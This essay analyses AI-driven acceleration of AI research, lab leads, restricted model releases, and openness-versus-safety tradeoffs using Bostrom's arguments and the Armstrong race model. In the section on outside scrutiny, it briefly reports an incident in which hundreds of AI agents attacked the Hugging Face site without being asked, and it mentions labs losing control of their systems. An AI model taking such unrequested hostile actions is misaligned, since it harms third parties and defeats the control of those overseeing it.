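METR had unusually close access to a lab for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including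 other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it believes rivals could still learn a good deal from how it does research.

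The jump could also be the late gain from reasoning models that nostalgebraist described. OpenAI had a similar jump in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to have caused it. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the redacted evidence.

OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

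*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue against rapid automation. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could do tasks almost 27 hours long with 80% reliability. Naam finds that this is 133 times the length that OpenAI's internal records imply, which is about 12 minutes. Benchmarks mostly use tidy tasks with clear answers, and research often isn't like that. But an agent that fails one time in five on short tasks can still save a lot of time if a researcher can quickly spot its mistakes.

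A speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times fits most of the evidence about Anthropic. But OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so one lab's advantage over the other must be much smaller.

### How long a lead does the faster lab gain?

Suppose two labs start at the same level, and one gets a tool that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. After six months, it has done work that would have taken nine months at the old pace, while its rival has done six months' worth. The leader reached the rival's current level after four months, so the rival is two months behind when it gets the same tool.

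The table shows the lag in months for this case and two others. In the last column, a new tool arrives every six months and multiplies research speed by another factor of 1.5, and the rival gets each tool six months late.

| Months since the start | Rival gets the tool at month 6 | Rival never gets it | New tool every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
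| 18 | 2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 2 | 8 | 4.8 |

In the first case, the lag stops growing when the rival gets the tool, but it doesn't shrink as long as the two labs work at the same speed. To catch up, the rival has to work faster than the leader for a while. If it worked 10% faster, perhaps because it could copy results that the leader had to search for, it would need 20 months to close the gap.

With a new tool every six months, the lag keeps growing but never reaches six months, because the rival goes through the same stages as the leader half a year later. The gap in capability, though, keeps widening. After two years, the leader is ahead by as much progress as either lab would have made in 24 months at the old pace, which the leader can now make in less than five months.

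If progress speeds up, a lead can stay the same in months and still become much more valuable. Suppose the top score on the capabilities index rises by 14 points a year. A lab six months behind is then 7 points behind, and if the pace doubles, it is 14 points behind. Customers might then refuse to use the trailing lab's model at any price, and a military advantage could become decisive.

### Does progress keep speeding up?

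Better models help labs find new ideas, but each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling in the quality of a lab's software makes its research 2^s times as fast, while the next doubling takes 2^b times as much work. Each doubling then takes 2^(b − s) times as long as the one before.

If research labour grows in step with software quality and compute stays fixed, s is 0.55 in Tadepalli's model. With b = 0.4, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. After ten doublings, progress is 2.8 times as fast, so a six-month lag represents a capability gap 2.8 times as large. With b = 0.7, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the same lag represents about a third of the original gap. Nobody knows b precisely enough to say which case applies.

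In the accelerating case, which some economists of AI call a *software intelligence explosion*, software improves faster and faster without more chips. Davidson concludes that this is less likely if many algorithms help only in very large training runs, but probably only slightly less likely, given how he thinks labs measure their progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers would need to double the company's overall pace. Growth in training compute provides part of the progress, so the search for better algorithms must go two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in that search, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses the figure is now about ten.

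Informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold speed-up are weak evidence. METR (2026) found problems with the sample size and wording of an earlier survey of Anthropic staff. In METR's 2025 study, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had made them about 20% slower.

If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled speed, so keeping up the pace will take ever more help from AI. But AI has supplied that help so far, and simply extrapolating the same trend leads to superhuman AI within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

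### What can rivals do about it?

Rivals can buy AI research assistants that are only slightly out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of publicly sold models, which show that these models are also quickly getting better at the kinds of work AI research involves. In the worked example, a rival with equal resources that bought every model on release would never fall further behind than the release delay, which SemiAnalysis put at about 114 days for a recent Anthropic model.

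A well-funded newcomer can afford the assistants. OpenAI valued its researchers' median use of agents at $2,400 per person per day in October, at list prices. For 100 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $60 million a year, or 3% of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in 2025. Heavy users would raise the total. Udinmwen reports daily bills of up to $23,000.

Newcomers can't always use the leading labs' models. Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in September 2025, and American labs generally forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. A lab that follows these rules can instead use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best public models in December. Researchers who move between labs also bring experience with agents, including knowledge of which tasks the agents tend to get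 wrong.

Compute for experiments is harder to replace. An agent can write a hundred variations on a training method in an afternoon, but the lab still has to train models to find out which of them work. Running many agents also takes chips, so a poorer lab can't easily use more labour to make up for running fewer experiments.

Revenue growth may be the stronger reason to expect leaders to pull away. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to produce better models. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A follower whose budget grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind even when both use the same research assistant.

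So far, the public record doesn't show leaders pulling away. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, but OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November 2026, and open-weight models were about as far behind as in earlier years. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models. Unreleased models could also hide a growing gap between what the labs can build.

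### Models that customers couldn't get

Access to the best models became more restricted in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

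The government went furthest with Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off everyone's access to both models, as Axios reported. Customers regained access on 1 July.

The withdrawal probably did little to protect Anthropic from imitation. It can't have delayed a rival that depended on those models by more than the 19 days it lasted. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July and must have done most of the work before the withdrawal began. Early government access could have a larger effect, since it might keep every new model off the market for an extra month. But labs already test their models internally for more than a month, so officials could examine a model during that testing.

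Limited release may work better when it lasts for months. Labs have restricted access most in cybersecurity, where open-weight models lag about twice as far behind as they do in general. Withholding models may have slowed imitators, but the leaders also advanced unusually far in this field, which would have widened the gap even without secrecy.

The June withdrawal gave competitors an opening. Axios reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was for a time the best available model for web programming. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, advertised its new Fugu Ultra as free of "the risk of export controls". The product sends each task to whichever publicly available model suits it, so losing one supplier matters less.

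But few of Anthropic's customers seem to have left for good. Its revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter. Growth had slowed, but the company was much larger by then and OpenAI was cutting prices, so the figures don't show how much of the slowdown the withdrawal caused.

Axios suggested that American labs may become wary of showing off their strongest models if the government might restrict them. A lab that keeps a model in-house can still use it for research but gives up the revenue from selling it. Anthropic would struggle to do that for long because it needs the money to pay for computing. Google could afford it more easily because its other businesses are very profitable.

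### Start-ups that bet on automated research

Some newcomers expect automation to help them rather than the leaders. A small company that can't hire thousands of researchers can still run thousands of agents if it has the chips. Recursive Superintelligence, co-founded by Richard Socher of You.com, reportedly raised about $500 million in 2026 to automate AI research.

Other companies apply a similar idea to the software around a model. In 2025 Sakana and academic partners published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that proposes changes to its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and builds on the ones that work. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to its underlying language model, which came from Anthropic. A newcomer can therefore automate part of the search for improvements without training a frontier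 model, but it still depends on a larger lab for much of the system's ability.

Noeri, which two Stanford professors founded in 2026, sells this kind of improvement. According to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026), its system studies a company's work and adjusts the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step. A person approves every change. Noeri can use both closed and open-weight models, so it benefits when the large labs improve theirs and doesn't have to outspend them.

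Automating research helps a start-up that wants to reach the frontier only if it trails established labs by more in researchers than in compute. Suppose an incumbent has 20 times as many researchers as an entrant and 10 times as much compute. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the incumbent's research goes about 15 times as fast. If agents take over all the research work, and each lab can run agents in proportion to its compute, the incumbent's lead in labour falls to tenfold and its research goes only 10 times as fast. But if the incumbent had just 5 times as many researchers before automation, its speed advantage would rise from about sevenfold to tenfold.

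The entrant's disadvantage in compute may be much larger than tenfold. At $2 an hour per chip, an entrant with $500 million could rent about 28,500 chips for a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had roughly 30 times that much compute for research and training at the end of 2025. A start-up with fully automated research would need either a method that gets far more from each experiment or investors willing to pay for many more chips.

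## How does openness affect safety in a close race?

A lab with a six-month lead can use some of that time to make its models safer, but a lab that is level with its rivals falls behind if it does the same. Openness helps followers catch up, so it may leave every lab less time for safety, even though it also lets more people check what the labs are doing.

### Bostrom's short-term and long-term claims

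The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined both effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing code and promptly publishing algorithms and ideas. He expects this to benefit society in the short term. Methods and software cost almost nothing to copy, so more people can use them, and he thinks the economic gains probably outweigh harms such as lost jobs and new weapons. He is less sure about the medium term, because firms may do less research if they can't keep the profits.

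His long-term claims are about AI that is at least as capable as people in general. He asks how openness affects two problems. The *control problem* is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Openness probably makes the control problem worse. If every lab has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so the race gets closer. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a lab that spends those six months in a close race loses its lead to a less careful one. The same happens if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one goes ahead without safeguards.

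Openness has a mixed effect on the political problem. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, but agreement may be harder to reach in a world with many independent powers. Bostrom also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same open code may all have the same flaw.

Timing matters too. A method that a lab publishes long before the dangerous stage would have spread by then anyway, so a lab could publish early and stop later. Sutskever proposed roughly this to Musk in 2016. But Bostrom points out that a policy the lab can reverse doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits.

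Under the lag formula used earlier, the leader would gain roughly 3.4 months if followers got every new method six months late. Secrecy would therefore provide a little over half of the six months in Bostrom's example, and only if the leader used all of the added time for safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a game. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. That AI works safely with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

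A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Each team then makes the best choice it can, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
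|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Their own capability x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) |

Here Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety can't exceed 1, and the last column applies as long as no team reaches that limit.

The first row comes from balancing a gain against a loss. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is seε/µ. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

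Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. Team A's capability is 1.6 and team B's is 1.2.

- **If neither knows anything,** both choose 2/(1 × 2) = 1. A wins, with no risk of disaster.
- **If each knows only its own capability,** each chooses half of it. A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster.
- **If both know everything,** A has to worry about B. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.1, and B could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1. B would accept a 90% chance of disaster, because a win for A is worth nothing to it. A therefore has to go down to 0.4, the gap between them, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

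Knowledge doesn't always do harm. If B's capability were only 0.2, A could see that it was far ahead and take every precaution, whereas a team that knew only its own capability would still run a 20% risk. But over all possible draws, ignorance is safest:

| Average chance of disaster (µ = 2) | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
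| Teams know their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everything | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk here because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. Each team also has a smaller chance of winning, so teams that know nothing about capabilities have less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

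Publishing methods brings the teams' capabilities closer together, which is like lowering µ. If µ falls from 2 to 1, the risk for two fully informed teams with enmity e = 1 rises from 42% to 67%. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries to build trust. If sharing also halved enmity, the risk would return to 42%, because with full information it depends only on µ/e.

Publishing benchmark scores has a different effect. The scores don't help a rival catch up, but they tell it how close it is.

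### What the model leaves out

The percentages are calculated from invented numbers, so only their direction is meaningful. In the model, each team chooses once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. Real labs choose repeatedly, and some safety work makes a product easier to sell, such as preventing a coding agent from deleting customers' files.

The model also assumes that teams are never wrong about each other. The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but in late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that Germany was far from having one. Better information in 1942 might have weakened the reason to hurry. But it might not have stopped the project, since work continued after the discovery and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of it.

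AI labs are somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. They can test each other's products on the day of release but can only guess at unreleased models. A lab that overestimates a rival's hidden progress may cut corners on safety unnecessarily.

### Why outsiders need to see inside

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because tests quickly show whether a system is capable. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may also care more about safety because they don't profit from the product.

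In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who was leaving to join METR, argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while outsiders cannot see what happens at the frontier, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

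An incident in 2026 shows how disclosure can help labs learn from each other's failures. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to, and METR published an investigation in August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI was speeding up AI research. He wrote that every lab should act as if the incident had happened to them. Anthropic would have had less to learn from if the details had stayed inside OpenAI.

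Outside checks don't require a lab to publish its methods. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, similar to what some bank supervisors already have. This is close to the partial openness that Bostrom recommends, in which outsiders can examine a lab's plans and help with its safety work. But it depends on the lab's cooperation, and everyone else must trust the evaluators about anything the lab won't let them publish.

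Secrecy also concentrates power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. His concern may be sincere, but a general slowdown would also benefit whichever company was ahead.

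### Can a lab publish only its safety work?

A safety method does little good if the lab that builds the most dangerous model doesn't know about it. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Anthropic has roughly followed this approach since 2023, publishing safety research and withholding most work on capabilities.

The best-known safety method shows that the two are hard to separate. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published a way to train a system on human preferences. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward for reinforcement learning. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that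 is very hard to write as a formula.

They wanted AI systems to pursue what people actually want. But the method also made language models much more useful. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same approach, and its success made the race much more intense.

Safety assessments can give away useful information as well, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on its research.

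Even a method that improves only safety may reduce risk less than it seems to. In 2022 Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues modelled developers who trade safety against performance. When safety becomes easier to achieve, these developers may push performance further, much as some drivers go faster in a safer car, and under some conditions this increases total risk.

A lab therefore has to judge each piece of work by what a rival could do with it. An accident report or a test that detects when a model is lying does little to help a rival build a stronger model, but a new training method may help a great deal, whatever the researchers intended.

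### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small test of whether a leading lab will give up some of its lead for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Better security also protects the lead, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model.

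Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to areas such as alignment. If they stay only six weeks, they will add about 11 person-years of work.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

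The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came to a very different estimate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the results of the group's model for the delay and for two kinds of waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
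| 14-day waiting period for each new frontier model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It is only about 6% of the six weeks, probably because Anthropic's other research continues. The company can still improve its existing models and training methods, so the next run may start late but use better methods.

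Amodei is counting how much later one model will arrive, while Lifland is estimating how much later AI in general will become dangerous. The delay could still make Anthropic's next model safer. But Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and a few days is far less than that.

Anthropic will also experiment with the 14-day waiting period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

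It is hard to tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount that autumn because of safety problems, in which case Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival. Embedded evaluators could check the first point, since they could see how the chips were used in December.

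A longer delay would probably require an agreement. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier labs wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a joint slowdown. Benton notes that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could be breaking competition law.

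### Should people who care about safety build a frontier lab?

Anthropic's founders thought that a careful lab at the frontier could make the whole industry safer. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". The lab publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and competitors copy its good practices because these attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading lab and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

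Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic starts two races at once. By racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it encourages others to do the same, and it also encourages them to copy safety standards that he thinks are still much too low.

RogerDearnaley, the commenter who mentioned OpenAI's slowdown, also gave an illustrative example in which things go well 80% of the time if a careful lab builds superintelligence first, and 60% if anyone else does. If the careful lab has a one in three chance of being first, its presence raises the overall odds of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. That calculation leaves out how an extra competitor affects the other labs. If the closer race lowers the odds by more than seven percentage points whoever wins, the world would have been better off without the careful lab.

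In the Armstrong model, adding a third team to the two fully informed ones raises the risk from 42% to 53%. But the model treats all teams as equally willing to cut corners, so it leaves out the advantage a careful lab is supposed to have. Nobody has good estimates of how much risk an extra team adds or how much a careful lab reduces it.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. Each company thinks it must win because only it would use AI responsibly, and he believes none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero,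 which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues for staying at the labs. He would prefer a global pause, but if there isn't one, he wants the leading safety-minded labs to stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts and use their very advanced models to work on alignment. He admits that this would be dangerous. The plan also requires those labs to be well ahead and have strong alignment teams, and both become less likely if careful people quit.

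Leaving can have an effect too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, important colleagues who were staying at the company publicly supported his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Amodei published his first call for a slowdown that weekend, but he gave other reasons for it, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignation prompted it. The colleagues' support probably did bring the resignation more attention.

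Bengio's appeal is more convincing for researchers who make models more capable than for those who test models for safety. A company that loses a safety tester will probably release the model anyway, perhaps with less testing. Progress slows at least a little if many of the people who improve training leave, unless they go to a rival.

Starting another frontier lab for the sake of safety is harder to justify now than it was in 2021. Several labs already compete at or near the frontier, and at least one of them was founded for this reason. A new one would need years to catch up before it had any lead to give up, and it would make the race closer in the meantime. LawZero may face the same problem. Bengio says it has a plan to secure billions more, and with that much money it could become a frontier competitor. Having no shareholders may not prevent this, since OpenAI had none when it started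 either.
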